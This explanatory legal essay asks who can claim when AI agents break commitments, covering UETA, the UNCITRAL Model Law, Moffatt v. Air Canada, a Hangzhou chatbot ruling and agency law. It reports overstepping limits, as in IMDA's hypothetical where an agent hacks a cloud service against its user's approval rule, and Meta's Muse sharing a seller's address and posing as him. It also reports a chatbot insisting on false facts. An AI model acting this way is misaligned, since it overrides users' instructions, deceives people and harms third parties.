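# Who can seek redress when an AI agent breaks a commitment

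## What it means for an AI agent to break a commitment, and who is affected

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions for someone. It can book a room, bargain over a price or answer a customer's question about refunds, and people act on what it tells them. A commitment is any statement by an AI agent that something is true or will happen, if someone could reasonably act on it, whether or not it forms a contract. When a commitment fails, the person who relied on it may want money back or want to get out of a deal. The legal questions are then whether that person may complain, against whom, on what ground and with what proof.

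Dots, the personal assistants inside OpenAI's ChatGPT, are a mass-market example. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported on December 2 that OpenAI had opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, after first limiting them to a $100 plan. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television whose price drops $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The Dot notices the drop, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

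ChatGPT Wallet, a tool through which Dots can pay, still requires the user to approve each purchase. It launched in November 2026, only for US subscribers to the more expensive plan. Users review the items, the total and the card, then approve with a check such as Face ID, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, category or period. Wagman argued in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only a faster checkout button. Once users stop approving each purchase, their protection depends on the instructions they gave beforehand and whether the agent follows them.

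The word "agent" can mislead here, because in law it means a person with power to act for another person, the principal, in dealings with others. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares legal agents with AI agents. A legal agent agrees to act under the principal's control, owes the principal loyalty, and is liable for exceeding their authority. For example, an assistant who has a $100 limit for an overnight courier and spends $150 may owe the extra $50. Software agrees to nothing and owns nothing, so when an AI agent overspends by $50, one of the people or companies involved has to bear the loss. The law of legal agents does not by itself settle which one.

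### Three kinds of commitment

A contract term is a promise that forms part of a bargain, such as a promise to provide a room for three nights at $120 each. The business breaches the term if it does not do what it promised when the time comes.

A statement of fact or policy describes how things are, such as that the pool is open or that a fare qualifies for a refund. A false statement is wrong from the moment the agent makes it, and the harm follows when someone acts on it. Riedl and Desai mention a real airline chatbot that authorised a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. Statements and contract terms can overlap. "You can cancel until Friday" describes a hotel's policy, but if a guest relies on it when booking, it probably becomes a term of the booking as well.

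An obedience promise is one that an agent makes to its own user, such as "I will not buy without asking". Companies now build such promises into their products. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users define what a Dot may do on its own, and lists custom rules and a separate check before a Dot acts. The exact promise depends on the settings. In OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, the options include approving one action, approving future low-risk actions as well, and, for some personal accounts, always allowing an action. A user who picks the low-risk option has agreed that the agent may take some actions without asking, so whether it broke its promise may depend on how the software classified the action.

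An agent can break an obedience promise even when no one else has done anything wrong. Wagman imagines an agent that has a $5,000 budget for a family holiday and books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

A keyboard sale in Toronto in September 2026 seems to have involved all three kinds. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, a buyer named Usman asked on Facebook Marketplace whether Matt Robb's keyboard was still for sale. Muse, an assistant Meta had released days earlier, answered in Robb's name, agreed a price and sent Robb's address. Usman drove over with his wife and daughter, texted that he had arrived and got the reply "yep I'm here!" Robb was out and knew nothing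 of the sale, and Usman gave up after 20 minutes.

The agreed sale did not happen, and the statement that Robb was there was false. It is disputed whether Muse also broke a promise to obey its user. Robb says that he entered the address as a pickup location but never allowed Muse to give it to buyers, and that Muse accepted low offers without asking him. Constantin reported in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (2026) that, according to Meta, Muse usually asks for permission. In *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026), Sood noted that Muse may have acted on permission it already had. Whether Muse disobeyed Robb affects his grievance but not Usman's.

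When an agent breaks a promise to obey, it can also hurt people who never heard of the promise. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), works through a hypothetical case discussed by more than 20 members of the country's legal community, whom IMDA brought together from government, universities and industry. Alice tells her assistant to check with her before it buys anything or opens sensitive data that she has not cleared. She then asks it to enrol her in a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The cloud service that stores her details is down for maintenance, and the agent hacks into it. In its written reasoning, the agent treats this as a high-impact step that would normally need Alice's approval, then notes that she is asleep and the class may fill up. The cloud company suffers more downtime and loses money. Other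 customers' documents become public, and some of those customers fall victim to identity theft. Following Alice's instruction would have protected the company and its customers, who had no part in it.

### A hotel booking in two versions

A single fictional case makes the disputes easier to follow. Ana uses an AI assistant to arrange a trip for herself and her mother.

In version A, the hotel uses its own AI agent to handle bookings. That agent promises Ana's assistant three refundable nights at $120 and an airport pickup for Ana's mother. The hotel then charges $190 a night and refuses the pickup. Ana pays $570 instead of $360, so she loses $210. Her mother pays $60 for a taxi.

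In version B, Ana asks her assistant for a refundable room and it books a non-refundable one for $500. The hotel offered the room on those terms, accepted the booking and is holding the room. Ana wants to cancel, but the hotel expects to be paid. Even if she gave the instruction Wagman suggests, "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", the hotel could not have known about it unless the assistant passed it on.

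Ana is on the receiving end of somebody else's agent in version A. In version B the trouble comes from her own.

### The parties behind a booking

More companies stand behind Ana's room than the one on the receipt. IMDA's paper lists seven sorts of party that might owe compensation or suffer a loss:

- the model developer, which supplies the AI model that an agent uses to reason and plan
- the tooling provider, which supplies the tools an agent calls, such as the software that clicks a "book" button
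- the platform provider, which runs a platform on which others build agents
- the system provider, which builds the agent
- the deployer, which uses an agent for its own business, as the hotel does in version A
- the end user, who is Ana
- third parties, on whom the effects fall

A working document in the paper's annex extends the list to nine by adding the firms that supply and run the "orchestration" layer, which coordinates the steps of a long task. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, OpenAI develops the models that Dots run on and also offers Dots to the public.

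Neither the model developer nor the user fully controls the agent. The developer shapes its basic behaviour but can see little of the bookings it will make. Ana knows exactly what she wants but can do little beyond typing instructions and watching. IMDA's group asked how much monitoring users should have to do, since constantly watching a general-purpose assistant would be a heavy burden.

In disputes about commitments, the important company on Ana's side is the provider, which offers an AI agent to users. On the hotel's side it is the deployer, the business that uses an agent to deal with others in its own name. (The EU's AI Act uses these two words a little differently, so a professional who uses an AI system at work can count as a deployer.) IMDA's last category, "third parties", needs splitting because it would include both the hotel in version B and Ana's mother in version A. The hotel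 dealt with Ana's assistant and can point to a booking, while the mother dealt with nobody. The hotel is a counterparty, the person or firm on the other side of a dealing with an AI agent. "Third party" is better kept for people like the mother, who are neither user, provider, deployer nor counterparty.

### What a complainant has to establish

People often ask whether someone in the mother's position "has standing", but the phrase combines three questions. The first is whether a particular court, tribunal or regulator will hear that person at all. This is standing in the strict sense, and each forum sets its own test. US federal courts, for instance, require a concrete injury. The second is whether the person has a cause of action, meaning a legal ground such as breach of contract or negligence. The third is whom to claim against.

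A complaint can get past one of these and fail at the next. Suppose the hotel in version B charges Ana's card. She can complain to her bank, but her grounds look weak. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026), Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification firm Nametag, says that banks treat a purchase by an authorised AI agent as the customer's responsibility. The article names American Express as the only card provider with protection against an agent's mistaken purchases. One executive's account is limited evidence of what every bank does, but it fits with ChatGPT Wallet preserving existing card protections for "eligible disputes". Constantin's example of such a dispute is a defective item, and Ana's room is not defective.

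Usman's difficulty, by contrast, is establishing who is responsible. A small-claims court might well hear him, and he can point to a false statement and a wasted journey. But Robb did not write the messages, and Meta was not selling the keyboard. Usman cannot claim against Muse either, because AI agents are not legal persons, as IMDA's group agreed. A claimant therefore needs a rule of attribution, which treats what a system did as the act of a particular person or company.

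Ana's mother may lack a legal ground for a claim because of privity, the rule that ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it or owe anything under it. If Ana and the hotel made a contract, the pickup was part of it, but her mother agreed nothing with the hotel and paid it nothing. Under this rule, Ana can bring a claim over the pickup but her mother, who lost $60, cannot, although most legal systems allow exceptions. Privity also limits whom a company's terms can bind. In IMDA's hypothetical, the terms Alice accepted make her responsible for whatever her agent does. The cloud company never agreed to those terms, so they cannot take away any claim it has against the provider.

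Someone without a contract can look to tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract, because tort duties apply whether or not anybody agreed to them. A claimant in contract usually has to prove the agreement, the breach and the loss, but not carelessness. For negligence, the tort that IMDA's group discussed most, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this caused a provable loss that was not too remote. The duty can be hard to prove. The group doubted that the company behind Alice's assistant was close enough to the cloud service and its customers to owe them one, since that would come near to owing everyone a duty. Most members still thought that contract and negligence could deal with many cases involving AI agents, but they expected claimants to struggle with the cost of proof and the number of companies involved.

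The choice between contract and tort can also change the amount. Contract damages aim to put the claimant where she would have been if the contract had been performed, which for Ana in version A means $210 for the room. Tort damages aim to put her where she would have been without the wrong. If Ana would otherwise have taken a room elsewhere at $150 a night, the false quote cost her the difference between $570 and $450, or $120.

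Between them, the two versions of Ana's trip could give rise to at least these complaints:

| Version | Who might complain | Against whom | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ana | The hotel | The extra $210 and the refused pickup |
| A | Ana's mother | The hotel | The $60 taxi |
| A | Ana or her mother | The company that built the hotel's agent | Promises that the hotel did not keep |
| A | The hotel | The company that built its agent | The cost of answering for those promises |
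| A | A public authority | The hotel | Prices that mislead customers |
| B | The hotel | Ana | Payment of $500 |
| B | Ana | The hotel | Release from the booking |
| B | Ana | The provider of her assistant | A booking against her instructions |
| B | The hotel | The provider of Ana's assistant | An empty room, if Ana escapes the booking |
| B | A public authority | The provider of Ana's assistant | The same fault across many users |

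## The view that whoever deploys the agent must answer for its promises

On this view, the offer of $120 a night in version A is the hotel's own offer, just as if a receptionist had made it by phone. The hotel chose to let software deal with its guests, and it saves on staff and keeps the revenue. Ana cannot see how the hotel set up its agent, or whether the price came from a table of rates or the model's guess. If she had to ring the hotel to confirm every answer, the agent would be useless to both of them. If the hotel could keep the bookings that suited it and disown the rest, it would profit from putting unreliable software in front of its customers.

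In law, the argument usually treats the AI agent as an instrument of whoever uses it. Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, a working paper from the National University of Singapore, contrasted this with the law of agency, which requires an agent to be a person. Someone who uses an instrument acts directly, so the instrument needs no legal status. They gave the example of a man who trains his dog to fetch beer from a neighbourhood shop, on the understanding that he will pay later. When the dog collects the beer, the owner owes the shop money, even though the dog is not his representative.

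Judges applied this reasoning to machines long before AI. A US appeals court held in 1933 that a coin-operated gas meter could make a sale "without any working human agency". In the English case of Thornton v. Shoe Lane Parking (1971), a driver made a contract with a garage owner when the machine at the entrance issued a ticket. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, points to State Farm v. Bockhorst (1972), in which a US court held an insurer to a policy renewal made by its computer. He also quotes a British Columbia judge: "Liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question."

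### What the US statutes provide

Most US states have written this view into law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person's review at the time. An AI agent that books rooms fits that definition.

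Under Section 14 of UETA, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms they settled on. An electronic agent and a person can also form one, for instance when a shopper clicks a button knowing that the click will complete the purchase. Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

The rule for two programs covers version A, in which Ana's assistant and the hotel's agent agreed on three refundable nights at $120. Perhaps no human at either end read the exchange, but the hotel cannot escape the contract by showing that nobody in its office saw the price.

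Section 14 assumes that each program belongs to one of the parties. That link comes from section 9, which attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The official comments treat an electronic agent's actions as those of the person using it. Seng and Tan note that the comments give the same reason as the older cases, that a tool has no will of its own and so whoever uses it is responsible for the results.

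The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is more cautious. Under section 101(h), courts may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Other law determines whether the action is attributable to that person. If a fraudster set up a fake booking agent in the hotel's name and took Ana's money, section 101(h) would not help her against the hotel unless some other rule made the hotel responsible for the fraudster's software.

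### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The Model Law on Automated Contracting contains a more explicit attribution rule. UNCITRAL, the United Nations' commission on trade law, adopted the text in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law is a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it.

Under Article 7, the parties' own agreement comes first. If both sides use a trading platform whose rules settle who answers for automated orders, those rules apply. Without such an agreement, the article attributes what an automated system does to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". A surprising outcome does not by itself change that attribution.

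Under the guide, that person is whoever has the strongest link to the action, judged from outside and in light of all the circumstances. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited from the action, the kind of contract, and what is customary in the trade or between the parties. The person does not have to know what the system was doing at each step. In version A, deployment, control and benefit all point to the hotel.

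The words "for that purpose" would matter in a case like the Toronto keyboard sale, where Meta's assistant Muse sent a buyer to Matt Robb's home without Robb's knowledge. If Ontario had enacted article 7, the buyer, Usman, would need to show that Robb was using Muse to deal with buyers. It would help Usman that Robb had listed the keyboard, entered a pickup address and stood to gain from a sale. But Meta designed and ran Muse, and Robb says he never allowed it to give out the address. Robb could not win just by saying the messages surprised him. The result would probably depend on which features he had switched on and what Meta had told him they did.

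Article 7 attributes an output to a person but leaves the legal consequences to other law. A hotel whose agent offers a room for $1 has made that offer, but the rules on mistaken promises may still release it. The Model Law also does not affect any claim a system's user has against the company supplying it. The hotel would answer to Ana first, and could then pursue whoever built its agent.

There is no sign yet that any country has adopted the Model Law. An overview of enactments from UNCITRAL (2026), dated September 1, 2026, lists none, but this is weak evidence because the overview has no column for the 2024 text. In May 2026, the Parliament of Mauritius' *Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026) recognised contracts formed through "automated message systems". But that phrase comes from a 2005 UN convention, whereas the Model Law refers to "automated systems", so the Act does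 not show that Mauritius adopted article 7.

Many more jurisdictions have adopted UNCITRAL's older texts. More than 100 have adopted its 1996 model law on electronic commerce, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. The Commonwealth's 2025 model law is meant to help member countries adopt the newer texts, including the one on automated contracting. In a May 2026 note, UNCITRAL (2026) called the uptake of its electronic-commerce texts uneven and set out a plan to merge them into one.

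Contracts may spread the rule sooner than legislation, because two businesses could agree to an attribution clause without waiting for a parliament. A consumer like Ana is more likely to find one already written into a company's terms of service. In July 2026 the commission told its staff to work with the European Law Institute and other expert bodies on model contract terms for automated contracting, according to ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL*, an account by a research centre that attended as an observer.

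### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a chatbot's promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online tribunal that hears small claims in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to another page on the site, where the policy did not allow requests after travel.

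Moffatt booked a flight out for 794.98 Canadian dollars and, five days later, a flight back for $845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the refund on November 17, well within the 90 days, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the chatbot had also supplied the link. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, claimed $880.

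Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The argument would have been weak even if a human employee had given the information, because businesses are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell customers in the course of the job.

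California has since barred this defence. Assembly Bill 316, in effect since January 1, 2026, stops companies from arguing that the AI system, and not the company, caused the harm, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Claimants still have to prove the rest of their case.

Moffatt had not named a legal ground. Rivers treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, a tort with five elements, each of which Moffatt had to show was more likely than not:

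- **Duty of care.** Air Canada was selling a service to a consumer, and that relationship was enough to create a duty.
- **An untrue or misleading statement.** The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy.
- **Negligence.** Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It replied that the correct rule was elsewhere on the site, but could not explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot or check one against the other.
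- **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was right and another wrong.
- **Loss.** Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

Air Canada also relied on the conditions in its tariff, the document that contains its contract terms, but it never filed the relevant part. Rivers held that it had therefore not proved a contractual defence. He worked out what the two flights would have cost at a base fare of $380, with taxes and charges added, and awarded the difference of $650.88. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02. (The itemised fares in the decision actually give a difference of $670.88. Two slips of $10 each seem to have cost Moffatt $20.)

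Moffatt won in tort, not contract. This limits how far the case helps other customers, because a business can defend itself in tort by showing that it took reasonable care. Seng and Tan had written that such care requires the person using an AI agent to select, test, operate and monitor it properly. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Sookman suggests that the airline might have defended the case by explaining how it had trained and tested the system, and he expects later disputes to concentrate on this. He adds that the airline does not appear to have relied on any website terms disclaiming liability, which are common for chatbots.

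Sookman also mentions a report that the chatbot did not use AI. If that is right, Rivers applied the established rule about programmed computers, and the decision offers little guidance on software that composes its own answers. The ruling of a small-claims tribunal also does not bind any court, in British Columbia or elsewhere. Judges can decide differently, as one in Hangzhou, China, did by declining to treat a chatbot's promise of compensation as the company's own.

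Even so, the reasoning about reliance does not depend on how the chatbot worked. A customer reading an answer on an airline's website cannot tell whether a programmer wrote it in advance or a model just generated it. If anything, the case for protecting the customer is stronger with a model, because nobody at the airline reads the answer before the customer does.

### When the customer's own assistant makes the mistake

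The same rule lets a merchant hold a customer to what her assistant ordered. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, imagine a shopping assistant that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one, and another that books a trip to Paris, France, for someone with a conference in Paris, Texas. To the shop or hotel, these may look like ordinary orders. Section 14 of UETA applies equally to a seller's software and a buyer's, so a contract can exist in both examples. Separate rules about errors determine whether the customer can undo it.

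In version A, attribution means that the offer from the hotel's agent counts as the hotel's, and the acceptance by Ana's assistant counts as hers. She therefore has a contract at $120 a night and can claim the $210 overcharge without proving that anyone was careless.

If a court decided that no contract had been formed at $120, Ana could claim negligent misrepresentation instead, as Moffatt did. This would be harder because she would have to show that the hotel had been careless, and a court would have to accept that she relied on the quote even though only her assistant had read it. The amount she could recover is also uncertain. Moffatt received the full value of a bereavement discount that Air Canada did offer to people who applied before they travelled. The hotel, however, may never have sold a room at $120, in which case a court might award Ana only the $120 in total that she would have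 saved by booking elsewhere at $150 a night.

On this view, the agent's promise of an airport pickup counts as the hotel's promise to Ana. Her mother would still need a tort claim or an exception to privity, the rule that only parties to a contract can enforce it, to recover the taxi fare herself.

In version B, the Model Law would attribute the non-refundable booking to Ana because she was using the assistant to book a hotel, even though she did not know which room it had picked. The provider would not become the hotel's customer just because it runs the assistant. The hotel could not see Ana's instruction, just as she could not see the hotel's settings in version A.

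The other reasons for attribution apply less well to her. A hotel can test its agent before guests use it, set a minimum price, and spread the cost of an occasional error over thousands of bookings. Ana can write a clear instruction, and she did. She benefits from the assistant but has little control over how it works. The main argument for making her pay the hotel is that the hotel did nothing wrong, and that somebody on her side of the deal should bear the loss. That argument does not show that the loss should stay with her once she has paid.

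Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who advocate treating AI agents as legal agents, made this point against the instrument theory. They distinguished three kinds of error: the user gives the wrong instruction, the software makes a contract the user did not authorise, or the software malfunctions. They argued that the instrument theory leaves the user primarily liable for all three. Seng and Tan answered with the example of eBay, where one program acts for the bidder, another for the seller and a third for eBay itself. Each person is responsible for their own program, but eBay is responsible for malfunctions because it developed and runs all three programs.

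That answer works when a single company controls the whole marketplace. No company does in version B, where the provider runs Ana's assistant, the hotel runs its booking system, and only an order for a $500 room passes between them. If the provider is to blame for the malfunction, Ana may have a claim against it, but that gives her no defence against the hotel.

### Terms that nobody chose

A more basic objection is that an instrument does not choose terms that nobody considered. A vending machine sells each item at the price its owner set. The hotel's AI agent in version A offered an airport pickup in words that nobody had written, and perhaps nobody at the hotel had thought of offering one. If so, saying that the hotel acted "through" its agent sounds like a fiction, because the hotel had formed no intention for the agent to carry out.

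UETA's official comments describe an electronic agent as working within the parameters of its programming. They add that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", by learning from experience and devising new instructions for itself. Courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent to take account of this, according to the comments.

Seng and Tan replied that a program can surprise people without making independent choices, because people decide what it should aim for and this sets the bounds of what it does. They mention the first Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course 37 seconds after launch and was destroyed. The cause seemed a mystery at first but was a simple software bug. They also mention AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Commentators took its 37th move in one game for a mistake, and later called it brilliant. Seng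 and Tan argued that the software in both cases was still operating within limits that people had set.

This shows that human decisions shaped the output, but not that the hotel made those decisions. A model's developer does much more to shape how it behaves than a hotel that adds a page of instructions. Part of the 2021 argument is also less convincing now. Seng and Tan relied on the fact that the systems of the time could not handle a wide variety of new tasks, which is much harder to say of assistants that shop, send email and negotiate on request. Their point about legal status remains more convincing, because software cannot own money or be sued. If the hotel is not bound by the promise of a pickup, nobody is, and the guest who relied on it bears the loss.

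A better reply is that a program's actions can be attributed to its deployer even if no one chose the particular term. UETA allows programs to form contracts on terms that no individual has reviewed. Under the Model Law, surprise alone does not defeat attribution, but it becomes relevant later, when a court considers whether the other side may hold the deployer to a mistake. Singapore's courts followed this order in Chwee Kin Keong v. Digilandmall.com (2004), where an online shop's website had automatically accepted orders for laser printers at very low prices. They held that the buyers had made contracts with the shop, then set those contracts aside because of the shop's mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal also treated attribution and mistake as separate questions in Quoine v. B2C2, a dispute over cryptocurrency trades between computer programs.

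It is sensible to put the burden on the deployer. A hotel that lets a model improvise has chosen to run a wider range of risks than one whose software reads prices from a table, and it can reduce those risks by capping discounts or having a person confirm anything unusual. A guest who is promised a free airport pickup has no reason to doubt it, because hotels do offer such things.

The instrument theory is less convincing when no employee would have had the authority to make the promise. If a receptionist promised a guest free accommodation for life, the hotel could reply that receptionists have no power to give that away and that the guest should have known it. On a strict reading of the theory, the hotel could not use this defence if its AI agent made the same promise, because the agent is a tool and has no authority to exceed. The hotel would have to rely on the law of mistake instead,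 and could find the agent's promise harder to escape than the receptionist's.

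## The view that only authorised promises bind

A hotel could refuse to honour a receptionist's promise of free accommodation for life, because she had no authority to make it. On this view, courts should apply the same test to AI agents. The hotel would owe nothing for an agent's promise unless it had allowed the agent to make that promise, or had led guests to think the agent could.

The argument starts from consent. A hotel that caps its agent's discounts at 10% has not agreed to a 60% discount just because the agent offers one. If everything the agent said bound the hotel, the hotel could lose any amount, and some customers would try to trick the software. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a small shop that Anthropic had its own AI agent run as an experiment. The agent was tricked over stocking tungsten cubes and sold items at a loss. Someone who talks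 a program into a ridiculous bargain deserves less protection than someone who accepts an ordinary offer.

Under this view, the hotel cannot rely on secret limits, because it is also bound by promises it appeared to allow. Desai and Riedl explain that without this rule, nobody would want to deal with representatives.

Asking first whether an assistant was authorised could also help people like Ana in version B, whose assistant booked a non-refundable room against her instructions. She could argue that she never agreed to the booking, whereas if it counts as hers simply because she used the software, she has to rely on the law of mistake to get out of it.

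### The Hangzhou judgment

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China rejected a chatbot's promise partly on this ground. The user, surnamed Liang, registered in March 2025 for a general-purpose chatbot that a technology company had built on its own language model. According to 浙江法治报 (2026), a legal newspaper in Zhejiang province, he asked it on June 29 about applying to a college. The chatbot described a campus that did not exist.

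Liang told the chatbot that it was wrong. It repeated that the campus was real and added, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan" (about $14,400), in City News Service's translation. When he gave it admissions information from the college's official website, the chatbot admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there on July 25, according to the same newspaper's article on liability for false AI information, *AI提供不实信息，有没有责任？* (2026). He claimed 9,999 yuan, about a tenth of what the chatbot had promised.

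The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, cites a court notice dated December 29, 2025, which announced that the judgment had already taken effect, although some accounts date the judgment to January 2026. The full text was still not public when they wrote in February, so the details of the reasoning are uncertain.

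Liang mainly argued that the promise bound the company. The court answered that an AI system is not a person under Chinese civil law and so cannot make a legally effective declaration of intent. It also found that the promise could not count as the company's own declaration, because the chatbot was not the company's agent, representative or messenger, and there was no evidence that the company had used it to convey a decision to pay compensation. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports this as a finding that the developer had not authorised the system to express intent on its behalf.

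The court also held that Liang could not reasonably have relied on the promise. A model's answers are uncertain by nature, and in the court's view neither common understanding nor business practice gave him reason to treat this answer as the company's commitment.

Liang argued separately that the false information had misled him. The court treated this as a tort claim and required him to show fault. It declined to apply strict product liability, under which a producer can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless. It considered the chatbot a service, with no stable quality standard that anyone could inspect, and thought strict liability would hold back innovation.

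The company therefore had to take reasonable steps to make its answers accurate, but did not have to guarantee that they were. It had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It had also completed the required security filings and used safeguards common in the industry. The court found that this was enough for a service that mostly wrote text and looked up information, though it would expect more of one that offered healthcare or psychological counselling. It also found that Liang had suffered no loss, because the false information had not affected Liang's later decisions.

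### A chatbot company and a hotel

The result depended heavily on the kind of business the company ran. Its chatbot answered questions about almost anything, and the company did not sell places at the college. The promise of compensation did concern the company's own money, but nothing in the accounts of the case suggests that the company used the chatbot to settle complaints.

A hotel that puts an AI agent on its booking page, by contrast, uses it to tell guests its prices and accept their bookings, which could count as conveying the hotel's intent even on the Hangzhou court's reasoning. In version A, Ana's assistant could reasonably accept a room rate that the hotel's own agent quoted. The chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* likewise described the airline's own fares.

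Two parts of the court's reasoning could still count against Ana. In the lawyers' account, the court looked for evidence that the company had used the chatbot to convey a "specific intention". The hotel probably had such an intention about a rate it had loaded into its system, but not about an airport pickup that the model made up. The court also remarked that a model's answers are inherently uncertain, which applies to the hotel's model too. Taken literally, that remark would let a business escape its promises by using less reliable software.

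Chinese courts may not go that far. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG concludes from this and other recent Chinese rulings that the courts expect more from a provider with more control and more commercial benefit. A hotel that takes bookings through its own agent has a lot of control and benefits commercially from the bookings.

Another Chinese incident, mentioned by Sixth Tone, is harder to classify. An AI system offered to sign a security guard's poetry to its company for 100,000 yuan and proposed a date for the signing, but the deal never happened. The guard would have a plausible claim if the company also published poetry and used the system to find writers, but if it only ran a chatbot, he would be in much the same position as Liang.

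### How agency law assigns claims

Agency law has detailed rules about promises that a representative had no permission to make. The usual reference in the United States is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. It summarises the law, and courts often follow it, although it does not bind them.

**Actual authority** is the permission that the principal (the person represented) gives the legal agent, including whatever the agent can reasonably infer from the instructions. In a later version of Desai and Riedl's courier example, the boss tells the assistant only that an urgent document must arrive by 9 the next morning, and sets no price limit. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. Given the urgency and the lack of a limit, the assistant probably had authority to choose FedEx.

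If the agent had actual authority, the principal and the third party can each enforce the contract against the other. If the assistant paid the $150, the boss has to reimburse the assistant. The boss has no claim against the assistant merely because a cheaper service was available.

**Apparent authority** covers promises that the principal seemed to allow but did not. The principal's own words or conduct must have led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. Riedl and Desai (2025) give the example of a vice-president of operations whose title appears on her business card and on a purchase order. Suppose her company has privately told her not to sign anything above $10,000, and she signs an order for $50,000. A supplier who did not know about the limit can probably hold the company to the order. The company can then claim its loss from her, because she disobeyed.

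An agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. Stern and Greenwood describe a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she may make contracts for the bar. Her statement is believable because the bar made her its manager, and a stranger saying the same thing would not bind the bar. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that English and Australian law have a similar rule called "ostensible authority".

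A principal **ratifies** an unauthorised deal by accepting it afterwards. The principal normally has to know the important facts, and cannot keep the good terms while rejecting the others. Desai and Riedl mention a business owner whose AI software quoted customers the wrong prices. He honoured the quotes, and such conduct can ratify a deal. After ratification, the principal and the other side can enforce the contract as if the agent had had permission. The principal usually gives up any complaint against the agent.

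**The warranty of authority** applies when the agent had no authority and the principal rejects the deal. The other side has no contract with the principal but can claim against the agent. Someone who makes a contract in another person's name implicitly promises that they have permission, and must compensate the other side if they do not. Sellers therefore do not have to check every representative's instructions. A legal agent who hides the principal's identity also becomes a party to the contract, since the seller had no way to judge whether the principal could pay.

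Under these rules, the other side can usually sue the principal if the agent had authority, or the agent if it did not. But an AI agent has no money and nobody can sue it, so if a court decides that it had no authority, the person who trusted it may bear the loss.

Riedl and Desai describe how this can happen to restaurants. Bots reserve tables and sell the reservations to diners. If nobody turns up and no payment card backs the booking, the restaurant can pursue only the bot's developer, provided it can identify them.

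The warranty could still apply if a company were the legal agent. Stern and Greenwood argue that the company running a shopping assistant may be the customer's legal agent, even though the assistant is not. A hotel could then claim against that company for a booking the customer never authorised. A court would first have to accept that the company was acting for the customer, not just supplying a tool. Stern and Greenwood expect the court to consider how the customer set up the assistant and what terms they accepted.

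### Why programs are not legal agents

The Restatement, the leading American text on agency, does not treat programs as legal agents, because they are not persons and cannot agree to anything. Its official comments describe them as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in unexpected ways. This supports the view that whoever deploys the software is responsible for it.

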